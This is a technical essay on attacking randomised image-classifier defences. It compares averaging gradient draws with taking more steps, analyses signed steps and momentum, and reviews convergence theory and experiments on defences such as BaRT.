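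The bound also describes an average over steps, and individual steps may be much worse. Ghadimi and Lan output a point chosen at random from those visited, because picking the one with the smallest gradient would require estimating every gradient accurately. For a single run, they guarantee only that the squared gradient at this random point has at most a 10% chance of being ten times the bound or more. To improve the odds, they make several independent runs, estimate the gradient at each run's output with fresh draws, and keep the point with the smallest estimate. Attackers who use random restarts also choose among several runs, but they compare losses or error rates, which are closer to what they want.

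### What concavity would add

Sitawarin and colleagues cite Ghadimi and Lan for a simpler statement, that the error after T steps is of order 1/T + σ/√T. They assume that H is "smooth and convex". For an attacker who maximises H, the assumption that makes this work is concavity. Under it, Ghadimi and Lan's result for convex minimisation carries over and limits the loss itself:

expected shortfall from the highest loss ≤ LD²/T + 2Dσ/√T,

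where D is the distance from the starting point to the maximum.

Even if the loss were convex, the attacker's gradient ascent could stop at a local maximum below the highest value. For example, the function H(δ) = δ² is convex, and its highest value on the interval from −1 to 2 is 4, but gradient ascent from δ = −0.1 moves left and stops at −1, where the value is 1. The loss of a deep network is in general neither convex nor concave, so the rate that Sitawarin and colleagues cite holds only if "error" means the squared gradient norm. Their practical conclusion, that an attacker gains from reducing the variance, holds under either reading because σ enters both bounds in the same way.

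### What changes with a budget

The gradient norm is the wrong measure of progress when the perturbation has a budget. In the two-feature example from the first section, the attack ended at δ = (−0.10, +0.10), a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. No point in the ball has a higher loss, yet the gradient at that corner is (−2.10, +1.05), and its norm is larger than at the start. The gradient points out of the ball, so the attacker can't follow it without exceeding the budget.

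One replacement is the gradient mapping, which measures how far a projected step would move the attacker:

G(δ) = (Π(δ + α∇H(δ)) − δ) / α,

where Π is projection onto the ball. If the step stays inside the ball, this is the ordinary gradient. At the corner above, projection undoes the whole step and G is zero, as it should be at a maximum. With exact gradients, the budget then costs nothing in the bound. Ghadimi, Lan and Zhang (2013), in *Mini-batch Stochastic Approximation Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Composite Optimization*, showed that after T projected steps the smallest squared gradient mapping is at most 2LΔ/T, so the example still takes 200 steps.

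Noise also causes a problem at the edge of the ball, because projection cancels outward steps but not inward ones. Suppose a pixel is at its upper limit and its true gradient is +0.1, so it should stay there. Individual draws give +1.1 or −0.9 with equal probability, so half the steps move the pixel inwards by 0.9α, an average of 0.45α per step. If the attacker averages 100 draws before each step, this falls to about 0.008α.

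With one draw per step, the pixel ends up hovering a few multiples of α inside its limit. A shorter step brings it closer, but the gradient mapping divides distances by α, so the mapping stays near 0.1 most of the time, however small α is. Ghadimi, Lan and Zhang avoided this problem by averaging several draws at every step. The total number of gradients in their result still grows as σ²/τ², where τ is the target for the squared gradient mapping, just as it does without a budget.

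Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges at the rate $O(k^{-1/4})$ on weakly convex functions*, removed the need to average by measuring progress differently. Their measure uses the Moreau envelope, which for an attacker is

H_λ(δ) = max over δ′ in the ball of [H(δ′) − ‖δ′ − δ‖²/(2λ)].

The envelope at δ is the highest loss available nearby, minus a penalty for distance from δ. If δ̂ is the point that achieves this value, the gradient of the envelope is (δ̂ − δ)/λ. A small gradient means that δ is close to δ̂, which is nearly stationary and has at least as high a loss as δ. Since λ stays fixed while α shrinks, a pixel that stays just inside its limit now counts as nearly right.

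With one draw per step and the best constant step size, Davis and Drusvyatskiy's bound on the expected squared gradient of the envelope is about 4M√(LΔ/T) for an L-smooth loss. M² is the largest expected squared length of a single-draw gradient, counting both the true gradient and the noise. If L = Δ = 1 and M² = 2, a target of 0.01 takes 320,000 steps. The 80,000 figure is for a different measure, so the two aren't directly comparable, but T depends on the target in the same way. *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions* (2018) extended the guarantee to a wider family of methods. *Step-Size Stability in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) still uses the envelope's gradient as its measure for non-convex problems.

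### Lower bounds

No algorithm can improve on the order of these rates for every smooth function. For exact gradients, Carmon and colleagues proved that for any algorithm there is an L-smooth function on which it needs at least a constant times LΔ/τ queries, where τ is now the target for the squared gradient norm. This holds even if the algorithm makes random choices and has access to all the higher derivatives. Plain gradient steps need at most 2LΔ/τ, so only the constant can be improved. Extra smoothness allows at most a slight improvement in the rate. Their companion paper, *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (2017), shows that if the second derivatives also change at a limited rate, deterministic algorithms that use only gradients still need on the order of 1/τ^(6/7) steps.

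*Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) proves a lower bound of a constant times LΔσ²/τ² for noisy gradients. (The paper states it for the gradient norm, so the exponent there is four instead of two.) Its hard function has a chain of roughly LΔ/τ coordinates. The gradient reveals the next coordinate only after the algorithm has moved the previous one far enough, and it stays large until the algorithm has moved all of them. On most draws, noise hides the next coordinate by setting its gradient entry to zero. With a small probability p, of order τ/σ², the entry is instead 1/p times its true value, which makes it correct on average. The algorithm therefore needs about σ²/τ draws for each coordinate, and multiplying this by the number of coordinates gives the bound.

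Noise multiplies the number of gradients needed only in non-concave problems. For concave maximisation, Arjevani and colleagues report that the smallest achievable number is a sum, of order √(LΔ/τ) + σ²/τ. In the worked example, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 10 + 100 = 110 gradients, against 100 × 100 = 10,000 without concavity. The lower bound for non-concave problems holds even for an algorithm that receives the exact value of H at every point. An attacker can need fewer gradients than this bound if the same random draw gives similar gradients at two nearby points.

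These lower bounds show how the number of gradients needed grows as the target shrinks, but they give almost no information about that number at a realistic target. Arjevani and colleagues give explicit constants for algorithms that leave a coordinate at zero until some gradient has been non-zero there, such as plain gradient steps from zero. With L = Δ = 1, the proof only applies when τ is below about 0.00005, more than 200 times smaller than the target in the example. At that threshold and with σ = 1, it shows that about ten gradients are necessary, while the upper bound is nearly four billion. Both bounds have the same order in τ, but their constants differ by a factor of several hundred million.

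### Do the rates describe real attacks?

The 80,000 steps are an upper bound, so they do not show that noise protects a classifier. The attacker is sure to have finished by then but may finish much earlier. Adding noise raises the upper bound without proving that any attack has become slower. A lower bound could in principle prove a slowdown, but only for the functions constructed in the proof. In Arjevani and colleagues' construction, the noise affects only the coordinate that the search needs next. Nothing suggests that randomly rotating or cropping an image does this. The proof also assumes that the algorithm learns about the function only by querying it, whereas a white-box attacker has the network's weights and can change the loss or the way gradients flow through the layers.

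The one-step gain gives a more useful estimate of the slowdown. Suppose the gradient norm stays at or above some value G during the attack. Choosing the best α in the full expression for the expected gain, before any simplification, gives a gain per step of at least

G⁴ / (2L(G² + σ²/m)).

Without noise, the guaranteed progress per step would be G²/(2L), so noise slows it by a factor of 1 + σ²/(mG²). The slowdown depends on the variance relative to the squared gradient, so the same noise that barely hinders an attack on a steep part of the loss can nearly stop it on a flat part. The next table gives the number of steps needed to raise the expected loss by 0.5 when L = σ = m = 1.

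| Gradient norm (G) | Steps without noise | Steps with noise | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,100 | 101 |

An image near a decision boundary may need only a small rise in the loss to be misclassified, and an ordinary network's loss is often steep there. An attack on such an image could succeed in twenty steps, even though the point it reaches is far from stationary. The theory's worst case is instead a long, gentle slope on which the gradient is never much larger than the target. However, some gradient estimates have a very high ratio of noise to signal, including the derivative-free estimate in the previous section.

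Even this slowdown factor is pessimistic, because the derivation assumes that the loss curves downwards as sharply as L in every direction. Noise reduces the expected gain only in directions where the loss curves downwards. On a linear loss without a budget, a noisy gradient step gains as much on average as an exact one. Suppose that the noise is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and that the loss curves downwards at the rate L in ten directions and is straight in all the others. Noise then reduces the expected gain by only 10/3,072, or about 0.3%, of the amount the derivation assumes.

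Other assumptions are less favourable to the attacker. Networks with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs, have discontinuous gradients, so no finite L exists for a single draw. Averaging over continuous noise can smooth H, but not every randomised defence adds such noise. A stationary point can also be useless to the attacker. On an overconfident network whose gradients round to zero, like the one Croce and Hein examined, an attack meets the theory's criterion before its first step and leaves the label unchanged.

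The largest gap between theory and practice may be the sign step. The derivation relies on errors cancelling over many steps, and taking signs can prevent this. In the earlier example of a pixel whose gradient is −1, −1 or +5 with equal probability, a sign attack with one draw per step moves the pixel down two times out of three, although it should go up, and more steps tend to move it further in the wrong direction. Averaging two draws before taking the sign reverses the drift, since five of the nine possible pairs have a positive sum. Extra draws can therefore correct a drift that extra steps cannot, an effect that is not reflected in the bound for raw gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues nevertheless found signed steps much stronger than raw ones in their ℓ∞ attacks, so sign steps are not a bad choice in general, even though they can cause drift.

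The number of steps needed to attack random input transformations varies widely between experiments. Sitawarin and colleagues' best attack needed more than a thousand. Among the objectives they compared, those with less variable gradients produced stronger attacks, but the objectives also differed in other ways, so variance may not be the only cause. Against random resizing and padding, Gao and colleagues reached a 100% success rate with 200 steps of one draw each, where an earlier evaluation had used 1,000 steps of 30 draws each.

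## Should the attacker take more steps or average more samples?

An attacker who can compute 1,000 gradients might take 1,000 steps with one draw each, or 100 steps that average ten draws each. For steps along the raw gradient, the two plans are equally efficient over a wide range, according to the bounds in the previous section. But attacks with an ℓ∞ budget usually take signed steps, and for these the answer depends on the shape of the noise. Many short steps work almost as well as averaging if the noise is symmetric, but if it is skewed, the signs of single draws can move a pixel in the wrong direction, no matter how short the steps are.

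### How often a noisy sign is wrong

Consider one pixel value whose gradient has mean μ over θ, and suppose that single draws scatter around μ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. The average of m draws has standard deviation s/√m, so its sign is wrong with probability

Φ(−√m |μ| / s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If |μ|/s = 0.1, the sign is wrong 46% of the time with one draw, 38% with ten and 16% with a hundred.

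An attack can still make progress with a 46% error rate because errors cancel over many steps. Each single-draw step moves the pixel by α in the right direction with probability 0.54 and in the wrong direction otherwise, an average advance of 0.08α. After 100 steps the average advance is 8α, with a standard deviation of about 10α, so the pixel's net movement is in the right direction about 79% of the time. An attacker who averages the same 100 draws before taking one step gets the sign right 84% of the time. Matching that with single-draw steps takes about 157 draws, or 1.57 times as many. This ratio tends to π/2 for weak signals, and the extra draws are needed because single-draw steps discard the size of each draw.

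Long steps make the price much higher, because the budget leaves the pixel little room. With ε = 8/255 and α = 4/255, two wrong steps from the centre take the pixel to the wrong edge. The next table shows where the pixel settles on average if |μ|/s stays at 0.1. A value of 100% means that it always sits at the correct edge of the budget, and 0% means no net progress. (If q is the probability of a wrong sign, each position is (1 − q)/q times as likely as the one a step further from the correct edge.)

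| Draws per step (m) | α = 4/255 | α = 1/255 | α = 0.5/255 | α = 0.1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 43% | 65% | 93% |
| 10 | 46% | 81% | 91% | 98% |
| 100 | 88% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

One draw per step with steps of 0.1/255 does about as well as ten draws per step with steps of 0.5/255. Travelling from the centre to the edge takes about 1,000 gradients with the smaller steps (1,000 steps of one gradient each) and about 650 with the larger steps (65 steps of ten gradients each).

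### When shorter steps cannot replace averaging

As the previous section showed, stepping by the sign of a single draw can make a pixel drift the wrong way when the noise is skewed. The drift is stronger if the pixel's gradient is +10 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. The mean gradient is +0.1, so the pixel should rise. But a single draw has the wrong sign 90% of the time, so the pixel falls by 0.8α per step on average until it reaches the lower edge of its allowed range. A shorter step only delays this. The direction of drift depends on whether the gradient is more often positive or negative, so it follows the sign of the median, which here is opposite to that of the mean.

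Averaging ten draws gives the correct sign 65% of the time. One draw of +10 outweighs nine of −1, so the average is positive unless all ten draws are −1, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰. Adding draws doesn't always help, however. With twelve draws, a single +10 no longer outweighs the other eleven, and the sign is right only 34% of the time. With 100 draws it is right 55% of the time, and with 1,000 about 84%. Progress is slow because the mean is only 3% of the standard deviation.

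A defence could produce a gradient like this if one random transformation in ten gave the pixel a large effect and the others gave it a small effect in the opposite direction. The attack experiments below do not isolate skewness, so we don't know how often it matters in practice.

Signed steps can also stall when a pixel's gradient is positive and negative equally often. Suppose the gradient for two pixels is (3, −1) or (−1, 3) with equal probability. The mean is (1, 1), so both pixels should rise, but every signed step from a single draw raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. The search moves back and forth along one diagonal and makes no net progress. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (2019) uses a counterexample with this pattern and attributes the failure to the loss of the gradient's magnitude. *Stochastic Sign Descent Methods* (2019)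 adds that, in the same counterexample, steps from outside the region where signs are useless lead back towards it. Averaging two draws restores progress here, because half the pairs contain one draw of each kind and give (1, 1).

### What theory guarantees for signed steps

The theory of signed steps comes mostly from research on training. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, studied them as a way to train a network on several machines, which save bandwidth by exchanging one sign per weight instead of a full number. Their analysis starts from a bound that holds for noise of any shape. If gᵢ is the true gradient of coordinate i and σᵢ the standard deviation of a single draw, the average of m draws has the wrong sign with probability at most

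σᵢ / (√m |gᵢ|).

A wrong sign on coordinate i makes the predicted gain smaller by 2α|gᵢ|. Multiplying this by the probability of a wrong sign cancels |gᵢ|, and leaves an expected cost of at most 2ασᵢ/√m. Small entries have the wrong sign most often, but they also do the least damage when they do. Adding up the coordinates gives

expected gain ≥ α(Σ|gᵢ| − 2Σσᵢ/√m) − (α²/2)ΣLᵢ,

where Lᵢ limits the curvature along coordinate i.

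In the bound for raw gradients, the noise term was proportional to α², so a shorter step reduced it faster than it reduced the gain. Here both are proportional to α. Shortening the step therefore removes the effect of curvature but leaves the noise as large relative to the gain, and only more draws reduce it. Bernstein and colleagues therefore use as many draws per step as there are steps. With 10,000 gradients, an attacker following their recipe would take 100 steps of 100 draws. Kornilov, Zmushko and colleagues (2025), in *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, allow the noise to have infinite variance. Their bound for a constant step also contains a noise term that the step size does not affect, and averaging draws is one of their remedies.

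These are worst-case bounds, and the skewed pixel shows that the worst case can occur. The guarantee improves if the noise is unimodal and symmetric (its distribution has a single peak and is symmetric about its mean). Let S = |gᵢ|/σᵢ. For S up to about 1.15, *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) bounds the probability of a wrong single-draw sign by ½ − S/(2√3). At S = 0.1 this is 47%, close to the exact 46% for Gaussian noise. With such noise, every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves in the right direction on average, so short steps with few draws can work.

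It is uncertain whether a randomised defence produces such noise. Bernstein and colleagues plotted the noise in the weight gradients of two networks during training and found it unimodal and roughly symmetric. But each gradient was an average over 128 or 256 images, and averaging brings almost any distribution closer to a Gaussian. The plots therefore reveal little about the gradient of one image under one random transformation. *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* (2025) calls the assumption strong and says that many types of noise violate it in practice.

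Bernstein and colleagues also give a skewed example, in which the rare value is 50 instead of 10. The mean is much larger relative to the spread, and thirty draws are enough to get the sign right 96% of the time. Skewness alone therefore doesn't determine how many draws an attacker needs.

### The direction of the whole gradient

An ℓ2 attack normalises the gradient instead of taking signs, so what matters is the angle between the estimate ĝ and the true gradient g. The estimate is g plus an error whose expected squared length is σ²/m, where σ² is now the variance summed over all pixels. If the noise is spread over many pixels, the error is nearly perpendicular to g, and the squared length of ĝ is close to its average, ‖g‖² + σ²/m. The cosine of the angle is then approximately

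‖g‖ / √(‖g‖² + σ²/m).

The table takes σ = 10‖g‖.

| Draws per step (m) | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 84° |
| 10 | 0.30 | 72° |
| 100 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 18° |

With one draw, the step is almost at right angles to the direction the attacker wants. On a nearly linear loss, a normalised step gains α‖g‖ times the cosine of the angle between the two, so averaging 100 draws makes each step gain about seven times as much for 100 times the computation. Single draws therefore gain much more per draw, though this comparison leaves out how much of the perturbation budget the noise uses up.

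Suppose the attacker uses raw gradients, their distribution does not change as δ moves, and projection never alters δ. After T single-draw steps of size α from zero, δ is α times the sum of the T gradients. One step of size Tα along the average of the same T gradients gives exactly the same δ, with the same signal and noise. Taking more steps therefore also averages the gradients. Gao and colleagues describe standard iterative attacks as containing an implicit expectation across iterations.

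The equivalence between taking more steps and averaging more samples weakens when the loss curves, because the gradient changes as the attacker moves and early samples become outdated. Very short steps keep the early samples relevant, but the attacker must take enough steps to cross the ball. Projection also breaks the equivalence, because clipping a pixel at the edge of the ball discards movement that would have cancelled later errors.

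An attacker can measure the noise before choosing m. The cosine between two independent single-draw gradients is approximately ‖g‖²/(‖g‖² + σ²), so a value near 0.01 means σ is about ten times ‖g‖. One pair gives only a rough value, so the attacker should average over several pairs.

### Attacking one set of draws, predicting with another

The classifier's prediction also depends on random draws that the attacker never sees in advance. In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, Däubener and Fischer (2022) analysed classifiers that average their outputs over several such draws. The attacker computes δ from one set of draws, and the defender then classifies x + δ with a fresh set.

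Let M be the correct class's lead over some wrong class, computed with the defender's draws. If the outputs are linear in the input, the perturbation changes this margin to

M − ‖∇M‖ · ‖δ‖ · cos α,

where α here stands for the angle between δ and the direction that lowers M fastest. The wrong class overtakes the correct one once ‖δ‖ exceeds M/(‖∇M‖ cos α). If M = 1 and ‖∇M‖ = 2, a perturbation in the best direction needs a length of 0.5, and one at a cosine of 0.5 needs a length of 1. If the cosine is zero or negative, no perturbation in that direction succeeds against that class. Real networks aren't linear, but in one test the condition predicted robust accuracy well for small perturbations.

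Averaging more samples during the attack raises the cosine. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Däubener and Fischer randomised the last layer of an adversarially trained network.

| Attack draws | Robust accuracy | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 0.203 |
| 5 | 45.0% | 0.255 |
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.268 |

The returns diminish roughly as the cosine formula predicts. Fitted to the first two cosines, with a constant factor for the signs and the defender's randomness, the formula gives a cosine of 0.265 for ten draws and a limit of about 0.276 as draws increase. More than ten draws would barely have changed the attack's direction on this network.

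Most of Däubener and Fischer's experiments used a single step, which gives errors no chance to cancel over time. They also ran PGD for 100 steps and found that more draws per step still made the attack stronger. However, the attack used 500 gradients with five draws per step and only 100 with one, so the result shows that extra gradients helped, but not that averaging was a better use of them than extra steps. Däubener and Fischer acknowledge that iterative attacks use more draws anyway and may need only a few per step.

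The number of draws the defender uses matters much less. When the defender predicts from a single draw, the gradient points further from the attacker's direction but is also longer, and the two effects cancel on average. This is because the expected value of ‖∇M‖ cos α depends only on the mean gradient and the attacker's direction. Däubener and Fischer attacked six networks using 100 draws for the attack and varied the defender's draws from one to 100. Robust accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for five of the networks and rose from 44.7% to 48.0% for the other.

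They also conclude that no number of attack draws can fully cancel the benefit of randomness, because the defender's draws keep the angle above zero. Their result on prediction draws weakens that conclusion. In the linear case, an attacker who knows the mean gradient exactly lowers the average margin by as much as if the classifier were not random. The defender's draws spread individual margins around this average, which corrects some of the averaged classifier's errors but introduces new ones.

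### Trading samples for steps in experiments

To test whether attackers need to average, Gao and colleagues took five defences that earlier researchers had broken with EOT and attacked each again with one draw per step. They calculated an attack's success rate only on images that did not already meet its goal.

| Defence | With EOT: T × m, step size | Success | One draw: T × m, step size | Success |
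|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30, 0.1 | 100% | 1,000 × 1, 0.001 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30, 0.1 | 100% | 200 × 1, 0.1 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10, 0.1 | 100% | 500 × 1, 0.1 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation | 100 × 1,000, 0.01 | 100% | 40,000 × 1, 0.1/255 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection | 100 × 40, 0.2/255 | 100% | 4,000 × 1, 0.1/255 | 96.1% |

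None of the single-draw attacks used more gradients than the original, and three used a tenth as many or fewer. The comparison for discontinuous activation understates the reduction, because the original code increased the number of samples from 100 to 1,000 at step 20 and then to 20,000 at step 40. A full run of 100 steps would therefore need over a million gradients.

The five cases are better evidence that EOT was unnecessary than they are for any one explanation of why. Averaging across steps could explain the results for random cropping and discontinuous activation, where Gao and colleagues cut the step size 100-fold and about 25-fold respectively. It can't have helped with random resizing, because the step size of 0.1 is more than three times the budget of 8/255, so each signed step sends every pixel to an edge of its allowed range, and the latest draw alone determines which edge. The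 gradients of different resized copies probably agreed well enough for one draw to suffice.

The attack on activation pruning used Adam, an optimiser that follows a running average of past gradients, so each update drew on more than one sample. Discontinuous activation is a deterministic defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, but attackers add random noise to the input to obtain a usable gradient. Statistical detection looks for inputs whose classification is suspiciously stable under noise.

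In other tests, Gao and colleagues held the number of gradients fixed. One defence rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. With 50 gradients, ten steps of five draws and 50 steps of one draw both succeeded on 100% of images in untargeted attacks and 99.0% in targeted ones. Another defence added noise of a randomly chosen type. Against it, targeted attacks with ten steps of ten draws and 100 steps of one draw both came close to 100%. Both plans were sufficient in these tests, but the success rates were too close to 100% to show which plan is more efficient.

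The two plans differed more under stronger noise. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers that add Gaussian noise to every pixel and take a majority vote. Other researchers had trained the networks on equally noisy images. At a noise level of 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, attacks with 100 steps and ten samples per step reached a targeted success rate of 40.3%. Attacks with 1,000 single-sample steps, which use the same number of gradients, reached 34.8%. With about 1,000 test images, the gap is roughly 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At a noise level of 0.25, single-sample attacks did well if they ran for enough steps.

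Part of the gap may come from the step sizes. Gao and colleagues tried 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and reported the best result for each attack. In the Gaussian pixel example above, a single-draw attack with steps of 0.5/255 gets 65% of the way to the correct edge, while one that averages ten draws gets 91%. The single-draw attack catches up at 0.1/255, below the smallest step they tried. Smaller steps might have narrowed the gap, although 1,000 steps of 0.1/255 would barely be enough to cross the budget.

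At the lower noise level, Gao and colleagues also found that the best step size depends on m. Single-draw attacks did better with small steps, whereas attacks that averaged needed larger ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that averaging makes longer steps safe by reducing the variance, as the bounds for raw gradients predict. Against discontinuous activation, they compared a single-draw attack using short steps with an averaging attack using long ones. The averaging attack made much faster progress per step, but the two attacks made almost the same progress per gradient. An evaluator who changes m without retuning the step size will therefore favour whichever attack the old step size suits.

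The perturbations retain some of the noise. With equal numbers of gradients, averaging produced slightly smoother perturbations than single draws did, and the difference was larger at higher noise levels and in targeted attacks. Averaging also improved success most in these conditions. A targeted attack must move towards one class, so it has fewer good directions and may need a more precise gradient.

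### Equal gradients, unequal time

Two attacks that compute the same number of gradients can take very different amounts of time. Steps must run one after another, because each starts where the last one ended, but the draws within a step can run in parallel. If a processor can compute ten gradients at once, an attack on one image with 100 steps of ten draws needs 100 rounds of computation, while an attack with 1,000 single-draw steps needs 1,000 rounds. Here, averaging ten draws per step cuts the running time by up to 90%.

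The advantage disappears when other images fill the processor. Gao and colleagues point out that if a batch of B images uses all the memory, the draws for each step must run one after another, and both attacks need T × m rounds. The attacker can run the draws together only if the memory holds m × B images. A researcher who tests a defence on thousands of images can keep the hardware busy with one draw per image at each step, so the number of gradients is a reasonable measure of how long an attack takes. Someone who attacks one image should usually average as many draws as fit in memory, since the extra draws add little time to each step.

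## How else can the attacker reduce the noise?

Averaging more draws and taking more steps both require computing more gradients. An attacker can also choose a loss whose gradient varies less between draws, or reuse information from earlier steps. Sitawarin and colleagues tested several such methods against Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). Their attack reduced measured robust accuracy from 71% to 6% on one data set, although lower variance may explain only part of the drop.

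### BaRT and its original claim

*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combines many individually weak defences into one, called BaRT. BaRT has 25 image transformations, such as adding noise, reducing colour precision and disturbing the image's frequency spectrum. For each image it selects up to ten at random, applies them in random order with random settings, and passes the result to an ordinary network. According to NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, the BaRT team could defeat each transformation on its own. They hoped that no single perturbation would work against every combination.

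On ImageNet, BaRT with ten transformations classified 65% of clean images correctly and 36% under attack. An adversarially trained network with a different architecture scored 1.5% under attack, and the claim of a 24-fold improvement comes from this comparison. Targeted attacks never succeeded against ten transformations. NVIDIA also counts the computing time an attacker needs in BaRT's favour, since the team's attacks took almost a year of it on its DGX machines. But that figure is for one particular attack, and a more efficient one could take much less.

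### Bias before noise

Reducing noise does little for an attacker whose gradients are wrong on average. Some of BaRT's transformations have no useful derivative, so its designers attacked it using BPDA, training a small network to imitate each transformation. To test this choice, Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it with 40 steps at ε = 16/255. The next table gives robust accuracy for the full defence and for a version with only differentiable transformations. Clean accuracy was about 88% for both.

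| Gradients used | Full BaRT | Differentiable only |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly learned stand-ins | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where available, stand-ins elsewhere | 25.2% | 26.1% |

All these attacks averaged gradients over random draws, so the large differences between rows suggest bias. The learned stand-ins did worse than ignoring the transformations altogether, probably in part because they were trained on clean images but, during an attack, receive images that other transformations have already changed. Errors also accumulate along the chain. If each of ten stand-ins preserved 90% of the gradient's alignment with the true gradient, and these fractions multiplied, about 35% would remain.

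When the attack used exact gradients where possible, the two versions had almost the same robust accuracy. The non-differentiable transformations had therefore protected BaRT mostly by giving the attack misleading gradients, which is an example of gradient masking. The 25% figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since it comes from a short attack.

Sitawarin and colleagues used only differentiable transformations in the rest of their study. For transformations that involve rounding, such as JPEG compression, they replaced round(x) with round(x) + (x − round(x))³, which has a usable derivative. The defence itself used this replacement, so the attacker could compute the exact gradient for each draw instead of approximating it.

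### A stronger attack on a tuned defence

To make the defence as strong as they could, the team tuned its transformations with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next. The final version for Imagenette selects 14 transformations from 18 types and averages the softmax outputs of 20 draws. The baseline attack maximised the expected cross-entropy with signed PGD steps. The new attack also used signed steps, but changed the loss, the optimiser and the way gradients pass through the network.

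The new loss is the margin loss of the mean logits. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient of a draw is the gradient of its margin multiplied by 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the draw gives to the correct class. If p_y is 0.999, 0.5 and 0.01 in three draws, their weights are 0.001, 0.5 and 0.99. The draw that is already wrong contributes most to the average, and the one the attacker most needs to change contributes almost nothing. The margin of the mean logits weights all three equally, so differences in confidence no longer add to the variance.

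The next change puts more weight on skip connections. In a residual network, each block computes a correction F(u) and adds it to its input u, so the gradient can pass through the block or skip past it. If J₁ and J₂ are the derivatives of two successive corrections, the full derivative is

(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁.

Sitawarin and colleagues deliberately biased the gradient by multiplying each J by 0.5, which leaves the skip path unchanged, halves the paths through one block and quarters the path through both. The technique came from transfer attacks, in which a perturbation computed on one network has to fool another. A randomised defence poses a similar problem because the perturbation has to work on draws the attacker never saw. Gradients through skip connections tend to carry low-level image information, which transfers better, so the team expected them to be more similar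 from draw to draw.

The table gives robust accuracy with ten draws per step and no momentum.

| Attack | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cross-entropy (baseline) | 82.3% | 73.4% | 71.7% |
| Cross-entropy of the mean softmax | 82.4% | 71.1% | 65.1% |
| Margin of the mean logits | 80.7% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| Margin with more weight on skip connections | 80.1% | 63.8% | 51.7% |

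The choice of loss hardly mattered at 50 steps, but after 800 steps the best and worst attacks were 20 percentage points apart. Two other techniques from transfer attacks weakened the margin attack: ignoring non-linear activations in the backward pass and targeting a particular class.

### Momentum

Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running total, called the velocity:

vₜ = μvₜ₋₁ + gₜ = gₜ + μgₜ₋₁ + μ²gₜ₋₂ + …

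The damping constant μ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how quickly old gradients fade. If the true gradient stays the same and the draws are independent, the weights add up to 1/(1 − μ). Dividing the velocity by this total gives an average with variance

σ²(1 − μ)/(1 + μ).

For μ = 0.9 this equals the variance of an average over 19 draws, and for μ = 0.99 over 199 draws, without computing any extra gradients. The drawback is that the gradients in the velocity are on average μ/(1 − μ) steps old, which is 9 steps for μ = 0.9 and 99 for μ = 0.99. If the gradient has changed direction in that time, the velocity will point the wrong way.

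Short raw-gradient steps already average over time, as the previous section showed, so momentum is partly redundant. But it can help where the budget interferes with that averaging. For example, the earlier pixel at its upper limit has a gradient of +1.1 or −0.9 with equal probability. Without momentum, half of its steps pull it inwards. With μ = 0.99, the velocity averages 10 with a standard deviation of about 7, so it points inwards only about 8% of the time. Momentum can also raise the loss faster, because steps grow longer where successive gradients agree.

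Sitawarin and colleagues found that the best damping constant varied between data sets and sets of transformations, and that results depended heavily on it. They therefore used aggregated momentum, which keeps B velocities with different damping constants and moves along their average:

v_b ← μ_b v_b + sign(ĝ) for each b, then δ ← δ + (α/B) Σ_b v_b.

Velocities with small constants react quickly when the gradient changes, while those with large constants suppress more noise. The attack used six velocities, though using four or more worked about equally well.

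Whether the attacker takes the sign before or after adding up the gradients may matter. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a momentum attack that scales each gradient to the same length, adds it to the velocity and moves by the velocity's sign. Every pixel then moves a full step, however weak the evidence for its direction. Aggregated momentum takes signs before adding them up, so a pixel with conflicting signs moves less. Momentum in itself does not guarantee a stronger attack. When Sitawarin and colleagues added a momentum method from transfer attacks to the margin loss, robust accuracy after 800 steps rose from 58.3% to 65.3%.

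### Results

| | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| Baseline EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

On Imagenette, the new attack removed almost all of the apparent robustness. On CIFAR-10, it gained only 3.9 percentage points over the baseline attack, which had already removed most of the apparent robustness there. A team testing only on CIFAR-10 could reasonably have concluded that the baseline attack was adequate.

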